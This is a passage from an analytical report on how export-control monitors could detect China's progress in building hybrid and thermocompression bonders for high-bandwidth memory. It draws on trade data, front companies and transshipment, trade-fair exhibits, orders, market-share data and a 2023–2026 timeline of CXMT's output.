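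An export licence application is probably the best record of these imports, as it normally names the item, the buyer and the intended use, but it exists only where the law requires a licence. American suppliers need one to sell to most Chinese toolmakers, because those firms are on the Entity List. According to McGuire, as of November 2025 allied governments had no comparable restriction on parts for Chinese toolmakers, except on components specially designed for tools whose export to all of China they control. Bonders are apparently not among those tools, so a German supplier could probably sell an encoder to a Chinese bonder maker without applying for a licence.

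American controls may have made the trade in machine parts harder for American officials to see. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Nikkei that European and Japanese firms can supply many of the parts that listed Chinese toolmakers can no longer get from the United States. When a sale moves to another country, its paperwork no longer goes through the American licensing system.

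Congress may change this. Reuters reported that in February 2026 the chairs of two House committees asked the administration to press allies for countrywide controls on all subcomponents that China cannot make itself. The MATCH Act also covers components as well as machines. Licensing would create records, but refusals would give Chinese toolmakers another reason to use domestic parts, which do not appear in trade records. A licence requirement would therefore be more useful to a monitor than a ban, provided that licences were nearly always granted.

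Suppliers' sales records can be just as revealing as customs data. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, used customer data from the five largest toolmakers. For four of them, companies now under American restrictions provided 45% of combined revenue from China between 2022 and 2024. Customs totals could not have shown this. However, getting the data took a congressional investigation, and some of it was more than three years old when published. It also covered finished machines, not parts. Parts makers' records may be less informative, because many of these companies sell through distributors and may not know the final user.

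Commercial vendors sell records of individual shipments. A monitor could use these to find a bonder maker's suppliers quickly if the entries were complete and accurate. One vendor, TradeInt, has a page titled *China Import Data for Semiconductor Manufacturing Machines Under HS Code 8486*. A companion page, *China Export Data for Semiconductor Equipment Parts Under HS Code 848690*, lists the fields as exporter, importer, countries, value, weight, quantity and ports. Its examples of Chinese firms exporting parts for chip machinery include the Guangzhou Tape Garment Company, and the destinations are Bangladesh, Kazakhstan and Armenia, so some shipments were probably filed under the wrong code. Many of these records also come from sea freight, so they may miss small parts such as encoders, which are likely to go by air.

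Licensing officials can also make end-user checks, in which they visit a buyer to see whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. Visits can settle cases that databases can't, but officials can make only a limited number of them. In China, American officials also need the cooperation of the commerce ministry, which could delay a visit or move the parts beforehand if it were protecting a secret program.

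### Front companies, detours and stockpiles

Any of these records can name the wrong buyer. McGuire describes GTX Semiconductor as a "cut out", a company set up to get around restrictions on its parent, the Chinese chip research centre ICRD. He also lists factories tied to Huawei that are often across the street from restricted ones. These buyers wanted goods for chip factories, but a toolmaker could use the same arrangement, as nuclear programs have. A new company deserves a closer look if it is near a restricted firm and orders very fine encoders.

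On 29 September 2025 the United States announced that subsidiaries at least half owned by listed firms would count as listed too. DQIndia's *China turns U.S. sanctions into an equipment boom* reports that Chinese chip factories had been getting restricted components through such affiliates, and that the American toolmaker Applied Materials expected the change to cut its revenue by about $600 million in fiscal 2026. This suggests sales to affiliates were large and, until then, legal. A month later the United States and China agreed to suspend the rule for a year, according to *米中協議の概要* (2025), a summary by the Japanese export-control centre CISTEC. Even in force, the rule would not cover a front company in which the listed firm owned 49%, or one that a friendly businessman owned outright.

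Transshipment means sending goods through a third country, which can hide their origin or destination. In 2025, China's equipment imports from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion and those from Singapore rose 17% to $5.7 billion, while direct imports from the United States fell by a third. This pattern is consistent with transshipment, but an analyst quoted by Nikkei attributes the rise mainly to American toolmakers expanding their factories in Southeast Asia. The three largest American toolmakers, which make machines in several countries, earned nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025, over nine times the direct American shipments in Nikkei's count. A sudden rise in encoder imports from a country that makes no encoders would be stronger evidence of transshipment.

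Stockpiled parts may be used long after they are bought, so import dates are a poor guide to when a toolmaker is building machines. China bought 90 of ASML's immersion lithography machines in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, according to McGuire, who regards this as stockpiling. Bonder parts are much easier to store. A few hundred encoders would fit in a cupboard, and a toolmaker that expected to lose its suppliers could buy several years' worth while such purchases were still routine. Chinese firms also take consumable parts out of one imported machine to repair another, an industry executive told Nikkei. A toolmaker could likewise take motors and cameras from old bonders used for phone chips, without any new import appearing.

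### When machine imports fall and part imports do not

If imports of finished bonders fall while imports of their parts hold steady, someone in the country may be building the machines. Either trend alone is weaker evidence. Bonder imports can fall for many reasons, for example because chipmakers have stopped expanding or bought early to avoid a ban, and steady imports of parts may only reflect repairs to existing machines. But in an ordinary slump, toolmakers and chipmakers would both cut back, so imports of parts would fall too.

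Some invented rates show the size of the effect. Without a toolmaking program, machine imports fall sharply in 30% of years, and parts imports hold steady in 20% of those, so the combination appears in 6% of years. With a program, machine imports fall sharply in 60% of years and parts imports hold steady in 75% of those, so the combination appears in 45% of years. The likelihood ratio is therefore 7.5, which would raise a 10% probability of a program to about 45%. The fall in machine imports alone has a ratio of 2 and would raise the probability only to 18%. Steady parts imports alone would barely change it.

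The main weakness of this argument is that countries also import parts for repairs. A country with thousands of foreign bonders will keep buying parts for them long after it stops buying new machines, which makes innocent cases of this pattern more common. Monitors could reduce the problem by separating parts that wear out, such as heaters, from stages and encoders, which usually last for years. They could use sellers' records for this, since customs codes don't separate the two groups.

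China's recent figures show the first half of the pattern for chip tools in general. Equipment imports fell 13% in the first four months of 2026, which SemiAnalysis links to capacity expanding more slowly. Domestic tools may also have replaced some imports, since Naura's revenue rose from 6.1 billion yuan in the whole of 2020 to 27.1 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. But lithography imports fell the most, by 28%, and the overall figure covers too many kinds of machine to be evidence about bonders.

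If part imports fell along with machine imports, whether this pointed to a program would depend on whether the state could make the parts itself. At the rates above, both fall in 24% of years without a program and 15% of years with one, so seeing both fall lowers the probability of a program from 10% to about 6.5%. Those rates assume that a program needs foreign parts. If it had good domestic parts instead, and part imports held steady in only a quarter of the years when machine imports fell, both would fall in 45% of years with a program. Seeing both fall would then raise the probability from 10% to about 17%.

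Sales figures could help a monitor tell whether parts imports are falling because of a slump or because toolmakers have switched to domestic parts. In a slump, domestic bonder makers should also be selling less. If their sales are growing while they import fewer parts, they are either using up a stockpile, which eventually runs out, or buying at home. A hidden toolmaker publishes no sales figures, so the monitor would instead need to know how good the country's encoders and heaters had become.

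## Trade-fair exhibits and deliveries to memory fabs

Finished machines are harder to hide than imported parts, which end up in workshops that outsiders rarely enter. A toolmaker that wants customers will exhibit its machine, and a chipmaker that likes it will order more. Monitors can use both exhibits and orders to judge how far a program has progressed. But in at least one Chinese case, a customer had tested the machine before it was exhibited, and even an order for fewer than ten machines could be significant.

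### What toolmakers showed in Shanghai

SEMICON China, the largest chip-industry event in Shanghai, opened on 25 March 2026. The exhibitors included Naura, Piotech, AMEC, ACM Research and Hwatsing, according to TrendForce's *Naura Reportedly Unveils Hybrid Bonding Tool at SEMICON China* (2026). The most important new machine for AI packaging was Naura's Qomola HPD30, a hybrid bonder that joins single dies to a 12-inch wafer.

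TrendForce, drawing on the Chinese outlet STAR Market Daily, gives performance figures for Naura's new etching machine but none for the bonder. A monitor would most want to know how accurately the bonder places dies and how many it places per hour. Neither figure means much alone, because a machine can usually place dies more accurately by working more slowly. The glossary in *2026年半年度报告* (2026), the half-year report of Piotech (拓荆科技), puts the alignment needed for die-to-wafer bonding at the scale of a hundred nanometres. A firm that advertises "nanometre-level" alignment, as Naura did for the startup Nuohe Jianwei, could mean five nanometres or several hundred.

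Other exhibits were less relevant. AMEC launched four products for etching, film deposition and tool components. ACM Research presented eight product series named after the planets and said that everything new on its stand had entered mass production. ACM mainly makes cleaning and copper-plating machines, which an HBM factory needs but which do not join dies. "Mass production" could mean either that ACM builds the machines in series or that a customer uses them to make chips for sale.

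Less information is available about Maxwell and U-Precision, two other firms that often appear in lists of Chinese HBM suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, published in January 2026 and based on a Korean newspaper report, says Maxwell has a hybrid bonder for stacking memory dies. According to the article, it was unclear whether the machine was ready for mass production, what U-Precision had to offer, or whether U-Precision was selling anything for HBM. The article lists Naura's HBM tools as etching, deposition and cleaning machines. Two months later Naura unveiled a bonder that had already been through a customer's trial, so the bonder was probably at the customer's site when the article appeared.

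Exhibitors can also stop coming. SiCarrier drew a lot of attention at the 2025 fair with a series of lithography tools named after famous mountains, but in 2026 only its subsidiaries attended. The company may have run into technical trouble, found enough customers or decided to keep quiet, and a visitor to the fair could not tell which.

### Models, prototypes and machines already sold

Visitors to a trade fair have limited means of telling whether an exhibited bonder is a mock-up, a working prototype or a copy of a machine that a chipmaker already uses. If the firm runs the machine at the fair, or hands out bonded samples that a laboratory can examine, it has at least a prototype. If it quotes a fixed price and delivery within a few months, it has probably built several. Most monitors would have only photographs and press reports, which seldom show which it is.

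The HPD30 was in or near the last group. STAR Market Daily reported during the fair that Naura was among the first Chinese firms to complete a customer's process tests for die-to-wafer hybrid bonding. According to Yicai Global, Naura reported bulk orders for the first half of the year, so those orders came no more than about three months after the unveiling, and some may have come before it.

This is much worse for monitors than the hypothetical 48-month program, in which the exhibit came a year before significant capacity. The order made sense for Naura. China has only a few chipmakers that could use such a bonder, and Naura already sells them other machines, so it did not need a fair to find its first customer. A small startup looking for buyers would be more likely to exhibit early.

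The Korean newspaper article *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도* (박유민, September 2026) describes machines at different stages of progress. Naura had launched two hybrid bonders, one for whole wafers and one for single dies, and the second had reached customer use. AMEC's plasma dicing machine, which cuts wafers into dies, was in trials with major Chinese customers, but the company had only begun to develop a machine that deposits the metal layer under the bumps. Hwatsing had already supplied polishing machines to the HBM line of a major Chinese memory maker and shipped its first new wafer-thinning machine for advanced memory.

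AsiaAI.FYI's *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (2026), an English summary drafted with AI, makes the general claim that much of the new equipment is in early validation. That fits AMEC's dicing machine, but not Hwatsing's polishing machines or, according to Naura, Naura's die-to-wafer bonder. A monitor who applied the claim to every machine would have thought the bonder was further from use than it was.

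### How outsiders learn of a delivery

Toolmakers announce their own deliveries and choose which figures to publish. 郭 (2026), in *拓荆科技上半年归母净利增长13倍 累计出货超3800个反应腔 三维集成设备新品持续拓展*, reported from Piotech's half-year results that the company had shipped more than 3,800 reaction chambers for its deposition machines by the middle of 2026, to about 100 production lines, with average uptime above 90%. For bonding equipment, 郭 could report only new products, "several" new customers and the kinds of chip involved. One new product is a fusion bonder for joining single dies to wafers, and another repairs gaps at the bonded surface. Since Piotech counts its reaction chambers so carefully, it presumably also knows how many bonders it has shipped, and it may have left that number out because it is small or commercially sensitive.

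Piotech (拓荆科技) told investors on 8 October 2026 that its factories could build more than 700 machines a year. That figure covers all its products, most of which deposit thin films, so it doesn't measure the company's capacity to build bonding equipment. Piotech had launched more than ten bonding and related measuring products, but the size of its product range is weak evidence of how many machines customers have bought.

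Stock exchanges can make a listed firm explain more. In December 2025, accountants filed a 75-page reply to the Shanghai exchange's questions about 拓荆科技's planned share sale. The reply covered the projects, the expected returns and the company's operations. But examiners ask such questions on behalf of investors, who may care more about profit margins than about which memory maker has a particular bonder.

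Tender notices can be far more specific, because they name the buyer and the winning bidder. *韓 디스플레이 장비 업체, CSOT 8.6세대 OLED 설비 대거 공급* (김, 2026) uses notices on the website ChinaBidding to identify SFA and other Korean suppliers to a new Chinese display plant. A similar notice for bonders at a memory factory would be excellent evidence and might appear before the machines arrived. But a chipmaker worried about sanctions can buy directly from a supplier it knows, and a secret packaging plant certainly would. Foreigners have also had less access to Chinese procurement records since 2023.

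A customer's prospectus could confirm a delivery. CXMT was preparing one of China's largest stock listings in years, according to *China memory makers fuel local chip equipment push* (Wang, 2026). But prospectuses tend to name only the largest suppliers. A few bonders worth perhaps $2 million each would be a tiny part of a memory maker's equipment spending, so its prospectus would probably not name their manufacturer.

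Market surveys are too broad, since they cover every kind of machine at once. Chinese tools made up about 23% of what Chinese chipmakers spent on equipment in 2025 and 35% of the tools installed in their factories, up from 25% a year earlier. These figures, reported by 이 (2026) in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, come from the Chinese research firm behind the trade outlet ijiwei.

The jump in the installed share is surprisingly large. If Chinese factories scrapped nothing and their stock of tools grew by a quarter in the year, three-quarters of the new tools would have to be Chinese. Those tools would account for only 23% of spending, so the average Chinese tool would cost about a tenth as much as the average foreign one. This is possible because foreign purchases include very expensive lithography machines, but the survey may also have changed how it counts. Either way, the jump is not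 evidence of progress in bonders, since the survey attributes the gains mostly to etching, deposition and supporting tools.

Reports about a single factory can mislead through their wording. In April 2026 Reuters reported that more than half of the equipment in one new Chinese memory factory might be domestic, including systems for "vertical chip-layer stacking". TrendForce's *China Memory Expansion Lifts Domestic Equipment Suppliers* (2026) connects this phrase with 3D flash memory, in which the factory builds layers of memory cells on a single wafer with etching and deposition machines. That step does not require a bonder, though the phrase could easily be taken to mean stacking dies for HBM.

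### Trial machines and repeat orders

When a customer wants to test a machine before buying it, Piotech supplies a "demo machine" under a "demo order", according to its half-year report. The demo machine is usually the first of a new model or for a new process. The order becomes a formal sale only after the machine passes the customer's process tests.

A bonder can therefore stand in a memory factory for months without adding to its maker's revenue. This may help explain why Piotech's bonding subsidiary, Jianke, had no revenue in the first quarter of 2025 although it had already shipped several products. A first sale can also be a sign that a machine delivered earlier has succeeded, rather than that a new one has arrived.

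A repeat order is the strongest public sign that a tool works, because the customer has seen the machine's faults and still wants another. But the second machine may also be for tests, or the government may want the customer to buy Chinese equipment. These explanations would be less likely if a second customer ordered the same model.

The table gives the reported status of several Chinese bonders. The entries for Naura, Nuohe Jianwei and Bai'ao Chemical come from Yicai Global and 张. Those for Piotech come from the broker 东海证券 (2026) and *拓荆科技混合键合验证通过 设备放量驱动盈利跃升* (2026), a summary of analysts' notes by the financial website 中财网. Those for Maxwell come from 证券时报's *迈为股份全自动D2W混合键合设备获客户追加订单* and another 中财网 summary, *迈为股份泛半导体订单爆发 平台化能力兑现业绩拐点* (2026).

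| Maker | Machine | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Naura | Qomola HPD30, die to wafer | Passed a trial by March 2026, bulk orders by June |
| Piotech | Bonders and machines that prepare surfaces for bonding | Repeat orders by January 2026 |
| Piotech | Dione 300 eX hybrid bonder | Passed a trial by November 2026 |
| Maxwell | Automatic die-to-wafer hybrid bonder | Follow-on order by October 2026 |
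| Nuohe Jianwei | Hybrid bonder | Repeat orders, but still on trial in October 2026 |
| Bai'ao Chemical (百傲化学) | Hybrid bonder | Delivered and on trial |

These accounts all come from the sellers, or from brokers and journalists who follow them. They include no confirmation from a memory maker and no machine count for any order.

A monitor should track models rather than companies, as the reports on Piotech show. In January 东海证券 reported repeat orders for Piotech's bonding equipment. In August *拓荆科技业绩爆发增长 影响几何？* (中财网, 2026) relayed a broker's view that the company's hybrid and fusion bonders had shipped for trials. In November its Dione 300 eX passed a trial. The brokers were probably describing different machines, but a monitor tracking only the company would see Piotech win repeat orders, go back to testing and then succeed again.

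Two reports from October 2026 also seem to conflict on the status of Maxwell's bonder. 张 wrote that it was still in trials, while 中财网 reported a follow-on purchase. 张 was quoting research by the broker 东兴证券, possibly its long study of hybrid bonding from early that year (东兴证券, 2026), in which case the information was many months old. 中财网 also names the chipmakers SMIC and YMTC as customers for Maxwell's semiconductor equipment in general, so the follow-on order may not have come from either of them.

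Sales figures give a rough check on the number of machines. Piotech's bonding and measuring equipment brought in 96 million yuan in 2024, about 49% more than in 2023, according to 东海证券. TrendForce's *Hanmi Reportedly Eyes Hybrid Bonders by 2027* (2025) puts the price of a hybrid bonder at more than 10 billion won, or nearly $7 million. At that price, Piotech's revenue would equal the sale of about two machines. Some of the revenue came from measuring instruments, and Piotech may have sold more bonders if it charged much less than foreign makers, but it was not selling dozens a year.

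Newer orders are harder to estimate. By mid-2026, customers had paid Piotech 5.13 billion yuan in advance for goods it had not yet delivered or booked as sales. If only 2% of that was for bonding equipment, that portion would exceed Jianke's entire 2024 revenue but barely change Piotech's total.

Every machine in the table that is clearly a bonder for single dies uses hybrid bonding, but today's HBM makers stack their dies with thermocompression or mass reflow. Hanmi's chairman said in July 2025 that thermocompression bonders would be good enough for the next two generations, HBM4 and HBM5, after an industry standards body relaxed the limit on package thickness. He has a commercial interest in saying so because Hanmi sells those machines, but current practice supports him. The exhibits and orders that attract the most attention may therefore be for machines that China's first HBM lines do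 not need. A simpler Chinese thermocompression bonder would matter more in the short term, but the press might not cover it.

### Why market shares miss bonders

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared countries' shares of the world market for chipmaking tools in 2019 and 2024. China's share of "advanced packaging" tools rose four percentage points to 7%, compared with 65% for the United States and 15% for Japan. China lost share in the other assembly and packaging classes, which include bonding tools.

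CSET's "advanced packaging" class contains only wafer-processing machines adapted for packaging, such as those that etch, clean or deposit films. CSET counts hybrid bonders and advanced thermocompression bonders as bonding tools, so the relevant trend for machines that join dies is the loss in bonding tools, not the gain in advanced packaging. That gain came from etching and cleaning machines (up ten points) and deposition machines (up three), while China lost two points each in lithography and polishing.

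That loss is only weak evidence that Chinese bonders were getting worse or selling badly. The bonding class also includes machines for much simpler chips, in which Chinese firms may have lost ground for unrelated reasons. Foreign sales of HBM bonders also boomed over the same period. If Chinese sales doubled while the world market tripled, China's share would fall by a third.

The figures also lag behind sales. They rest on revenue that toolmakers report to the research firm TechInsights, which last updated the data CSET used in May 2025. A bonder sold in January 2024 would have appeared about 16 months after the sale, and even longer after the trial that preceded it. The HPD30 and most of the orders in the table are too recent to appear.

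The most serious gap for a monitor is that the data leave out tools that a conglomerate makes solely for its own use. An electronics group that built bonders for its own packaging plant would have no sales to report, so its machines would not change China's share. The data also do not show where each machine went. CSET warns against using market shares to judge whether a company has developed a particular capability. They are better suited to showing which industries have grown over several years.

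### How few machines would be enough

A state does not need a large share of the bonder market to package a significant number of AI chips. Turning round the earlier formula for a ceiling on output gives the number of machines it would need:

machines = (processors × stacks × dies per stack) ÷ (yield × joins per hour × hours per year)

A state that wanted 100,000 AI processors a year, each with eight stacks of eight memory dies, would need 6.4 million successful joins. If only 30% of the output met specification, its machines would have to make about 21.3 million. A bonder that makes 500 joins an hour for 6,000 hours a year makes 3 million, so the state would need 7.1 bonders, or eight in practice.

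The rate of 500 joins an hour is an assumption, because there seems to be no public figure for how fast a Chinese bonder runs on a memory maker's line. A bonder's advertised top speed would be too high, since it leaves out stops for cleaning and realignment. The table therefore varies speed as well as yield, and rounds up to whole machines.

| Joins per hour | 10% yield | 30% yield | 50% yield | 80% yield |
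|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 107 | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| 300 | 36 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| 500 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

More than a few dozen bonders would be needed only if the machine were both slow and unreliable. The assumption of 6,000 working hours a year, or 68% of the year, is fairly cautious. If a bonder could match the 90% uptime that Piotech reports for its deposition machines, six bonders would be enough instead of eight. Stacks of sixteen dies would double the number needed. A factory using mass reflow might need fewer placement machines, because each one can move on to the next die without waiting for the joint to heat and cool.

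Joining the finished stacks and processors to their interposers adds little work. Each device needs nine more joins, one for the processor and eight for the stacks. Even if a tenth of the devices failed at this stage, this step would require 1 million joins a year, a third of what one machine could do in that time at the same speed.

Small improvements in the bonder can raise yield sharply. If each join succeeds independently and nothing else goes wrong, a stack of eight has a 30% chance of being good when each join works 86% of the time. Raising that to 95% lifts the stack's chance to 66% and cuts the number of machines needed for the same output by more than half. A state could therefore double its output without buying another bonder, because its engineers had learned to run the ones they had, and a monitor who knew the exact number of machines would miss the increase.

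The calculation also assumes that the factory tests its stacks and throws away the bad ones before joining them to a processor. If it could not test them first, and 30% of stacks were good, the chance that all eight stacks on a device worked would be less than one in 10,000.

Poor yield is easier to notice in the supply of memory dies than in the number of bonders. The state would use 21.3 million dies at a 30% yield, wasting nearly 15 million of them, but only 8 million at an 80% yield. Monitors who also tracked memory production might notice the extra dies even if they had missed every bonder.

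Eight machines are few by industry standards. They would cost about $16 million at Hanmi's price for a thermocompression bonder, while eight hybrid bonders would cost a little over $50 million at the foreign price. Hanmi's 44.2 billion won order for HBM4 bonders covered around 15 machines. Naura reports "bulk orders" without giving a number, so they could be enough to supply this entire program or less than a quarter of it.

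Trial machines matter for the same reason. On the figures above, one bonder could serve about 14,000 processors a year. A customer that kept running one trial machine from each of several makers would have a modest production line before any of them announced a repeat order.

A repeat order from a listed company would still give some warning. Suppose a memory maker orders eight bonders in January and receives them in July. SemiAnalysis estimates 6 to 18 months from delivery to production, so volume use would begin between the following January and the January after that. The toolmaker would mention the order in its half-year results at the end of August, giving about 4 to 16 months' warning. An order placed in July might not become public until the annual report the following April, which would give 2 to 14 months' warning. A government that needed a year to respond would usually be too late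 in either case.

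## Did the signs come before the capacity? China, 2023 to 2026

China's effort to make its own high-bandwidth memory is the best available test of these lead times because it has begun to produce memory. Outsiders anticipated the memory years in advance but learned of Chinese bonders much later, and public sources still do not show whether any of those bonders were used to make it.

### The dates

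Patents came first. *Chinese firms make headway in producing high bandwidth memory for AI chipsets* (Potkin and Baptista) reports that CXMT had filed almost 130 HBM-related patents in China, Taiwan and the United States by May 2024. Fourteen became public in 2022, 46 in 2023 and 69 in the first months of 2024, when the monthly rate was roughly four times that of 2023.

In early 2024, Nikkei Asia's *China’s CXMT aims to build country’s first advanced memory chips for AI* reported that CXMT had made die stacking a priority in 2023. CXMT had already received American and Japanese machines suitable for assembling HBM. In March the Wuhan chipmaker XMC, which has the same parent as YMTC, invited bids for an HBM line, as Chan reported in *Chinese foundry to set up production line for HBM memory*. By mid-May CXMT and the packaging firm Tongfu were showing sample stacks to clients, according to a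 Reuters story summarised in TechNode's *Chinese firms CXMT and Wuhan Xinxin make progress in high bandwidth memory* (2024).

The test uses two reports of output as its end points. In August 2024, TrendForce's *ChangXin Memory Technologies in China Has Reportedly Begun Mass Production of HBM2* relayed a claim that ChangXin (CXMT) had begun mass-producing HBM2, an old generation of high-bandwidth memory. On 31 August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, a much newer generation.

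The table counts the months from each sign to these two reports. A negative number means the sign came after the output. The earliest press report cited here on a Chinese thermocompression bonder is TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025), which names PrecisioNext's Loong series as the only Chinese contender.

| Sign | First public example | Months before HBM2 report | Months before HBM3E report |
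|---|---|---|---|
| HBM patents | CXMT, 2022 | 20 to 31 | 44 to 55 |
| Purchase of foreign machines | CXMT, early 2024 | about 6 | about 30 |
| Tender for an HBM line | XMC, March 2024 | 5 | 29 |
| Sample stacks | CXMT and Tongfu, May 2024 | 3 | 27 |
| Chinese thermocompression bonder in the press | PrecisioNext, May 2025 | −9 | 15 |
| Big Fund III money for a bonder maker | Piotech Jianke, September 2025 | −13 | 11 |
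| Repeat orders for Chinese bonding equipment | Piotech, January 2026 | −17 | 7 |
| Chinese die-to-wafer bonder at a trade fair | Naura, March 2026 | −19 | 5 |

The government in the earlier example needed two months to analyse a sign and twelve to respond. With HBM3E as the benchmark, every sign of the memory effort would have left that government at least a year to spare. The PrecisioNext report would have left it one month to spare, and the other signs of Chinese toolmaking came too late for it to respond in time.

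The early rows make the signs look easier to spot than they were. In 2022 a monitor would have had to pick 14 CXMT patents out of many others and guess that they would lead to a product. The later rows may slightly understate how early the signs were visible, since a specialist could have found Jianke in the company registry in 2020. Job adverts and imported parts are missing because nobody seems to have published a dated example of either for a Chinese bonder.

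A bigger problem is that both columns measure the time until Chinese memory appeared, not the time until unmonitored packaging capacity did. Measuring the time to capacity would require the date when Chinese bonders went into volume use, which no public source gives.

### What CXMT and XMC have produced

The HBM2 report came about two years ahead of expectations. Nikkei Asia had earlier estimated that CXMT needed one to two years to reach mass production, and the claim came about six months later. But Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 only about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month, or 2%, went to HBM. A monitor who concluded in August 2024 that the capacity existed would have been at least a year early.

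HBM3, the generation after HBM2, fell behind schedule instead. According to Fan and Li's *CXMT's surprise HBM3 sprint puts Samsung, SK Hynix on alert*, CXMT planned in June 2025 to deliver samples by the end of the year. It seems to have done so, since Han and Li's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported in October that Huawei had some. But Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that production was delayed to the second half of 2026. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues thought that CXMT was still struggling to make stacks of eight dies reliably, and they saw a growing chance that it would skip HBM3.

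CXMT then produced HBM3E memory. Two Chinese chip designers, Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, were testing it in August, and CXMT planned to expand production in 2027, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this output risk production, meaning that a factory makes chips before it has finished proving the process.

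*CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) summarises figures that Reuters added on 28 October, citing two people familiar with the matter. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E met specification, against around 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months anyway, because Chinese chip designers could not get enough memory elsewhere. In tests its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, so CXMT's delayed HBM3 may in effect have arrived labelled as HBM3E.

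A yield of 20% to 30% can result mostly from defective memory dies rather than bad bonders. Wang and colleagues model CXMT's eight-die HBM3 by assuming that about 35% of the memory dies pass their tests on the wafer and about 70% of the stacks built from good dies work, which gives an overall yield of roughly 25%. In this model, most of the loss happens before bonding. Wang and colleagues also call die stacking the "major obstacle", which is hard to reconcile with their figures. Reuters' sources did not give separate die and stacking yields for HBM3E.

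XMC provides less evidence. Company records described a factory for 3,000 HBM wafers a month, with construction due to start in February 2024. According to TrendForce, the tender covered 16 sets of equipment for stacking whole wafers. With eight wafers to a stack, 3,000 wafers need 2,625 bonds a month, or about five an hour if the line runs 500 hours a month. The 16 sets presumably covered other steps as well, so only a few can have been bonders. The tender was also issued before a supplier was chosen, so it could not show who would make them.

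Tom's Hardware reported that by January 2026 XMC had bought equipment but was still developing its through-silicon vias. It would also need memory dies from a company such as CXMT. The tender was a sign of a real project, but 22 months later the project had no known output.

Another announcement was better timed. CXMT's parent planned to open a $2.4 billion HBM packaging plant in Shanghai by mid-2026, according to 3DTested's *Chinese memory maker gets $2.4 billion to build HBM for AI processors*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The plant would have a capacity of "30,000 units per month". If the units are wafers, that equals Wang and colleagues' estimate of CXMT's entire HBM production at the end of 2026. If they are finished stacks, that is enough for only 90,000 four-stack processors a year.

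CXMT's prospectus would not have provided a sign, because it does not mention HBM. About 99% of the company's 2025 revenue came from ordinary memory, so it could omit HBM without misdescribing its business. Leaving a product out of a filing is weak evidence that a company is not working on it, even when the company is listing on a stock exchange.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has modelled how many Ascend AI chips Huawei can make from each source of memory. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million.

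| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the chips would contain Chinese HBM. Epoch AI bases that figure on SemiAnalysis' estimates of CXMT's HBM wafers. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the output, and that XMC makes a tenth as much and sells all of it to Huawei. It treats each annual wafer figure as the rate reached at the end of the year and allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip.

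Without these two timing assumptions, the 2026 estimate would be four times as high, at nearly a million chips from the same wafers. The assumptions are sensible for a factory that is expanding quickly, so a monitor who skipped them would badly overestimate the capacity.

The estimate of 240,000 may still be too high. The 950DT needs memory of at least HBM3 class and was due only in the last quarter of 2026. In late October CXMT had not begun even limited production of HBM3E, and on 25 November *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet. The estimate could be consistent with these reports if CXMT was already supplying Huawei with a custom design, which Wang and colleagues expect it to do at some point.

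The foreign stockpile is easier to check. Epoch AI starts with 13 million memory stacks of 16 gigabytes each and assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 166 million gigabytes. Earlier chips used up about 122 million, including those lost to packaging failures. The remaining 45 million are enough for 280,000 Ascend 910Cs if one in five fails in packaging. The memory for the other 150,000 comes from smuggling in 2025.

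The smuggling figures are much less certain. Two distributors of Samsung products allegedly sent HBM to China, so Epoch AI assumes that unusual jumps in their revenue came from smuggled memory sold at $15 a gigabyte. It calls the resulting estimate highly speculative. If the true price was twice as high, the same revenue would represent half as much memory.

Even if the figure of 240,000 chips is right, stacking their memory takes very few bonders. The version of the 950DT in the model has four stacks of eight dies, so the chips would contain 7.7 million memory dies. If 70% of stacks work, that takes about 11 million joins. Four bonders could do it at 500 joins an hour for 6,000 hours a year. At 100 joins an hour, it would take 19. If the losses that Reuters reported all occurred in stacking, the yield would be 25% and it would take 11 of the faster machines.

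### Huawei's memory without a maker

In September 2025 Huawei announced that the Ascend 950PR would ship in early 2026 with in-house HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* reported that the first product launched with 112 gigabytes of HiBL 1.0 memory. The 950DT was to use another type, HiZQ 2.0. Huawei has not named a maker for either memory type.

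A monitor would have had some notice before the 950PR went into production. Potkin and Baptista reported in May 2024, 20 to 22 months earlier, that Huawei aimed to produce HBM2 with other Chinese companies by 2026. Huawei's own announcement came only four to six months before production. Neither the report nor the announcement identified the factory that a monitor would need to watch.

CXMT is the obvious candidate, since it had sent Huawei samples. An earlier report placed Fujian Jinhua, a memory maker under American sanctions, in a Huawei-led HBM group. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (Amir, 2026) reported claims that Huawei runs memory factories with SwaySure, another Chinese firm. Huawei denied the claims. A brand name on a data sheet is equally consistent with all of these, and also with foreign dies in a Huawei package.

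HiBL 1.0 may not be HBM at all. Epoch AI thinks that it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, and its case rests on several clues:

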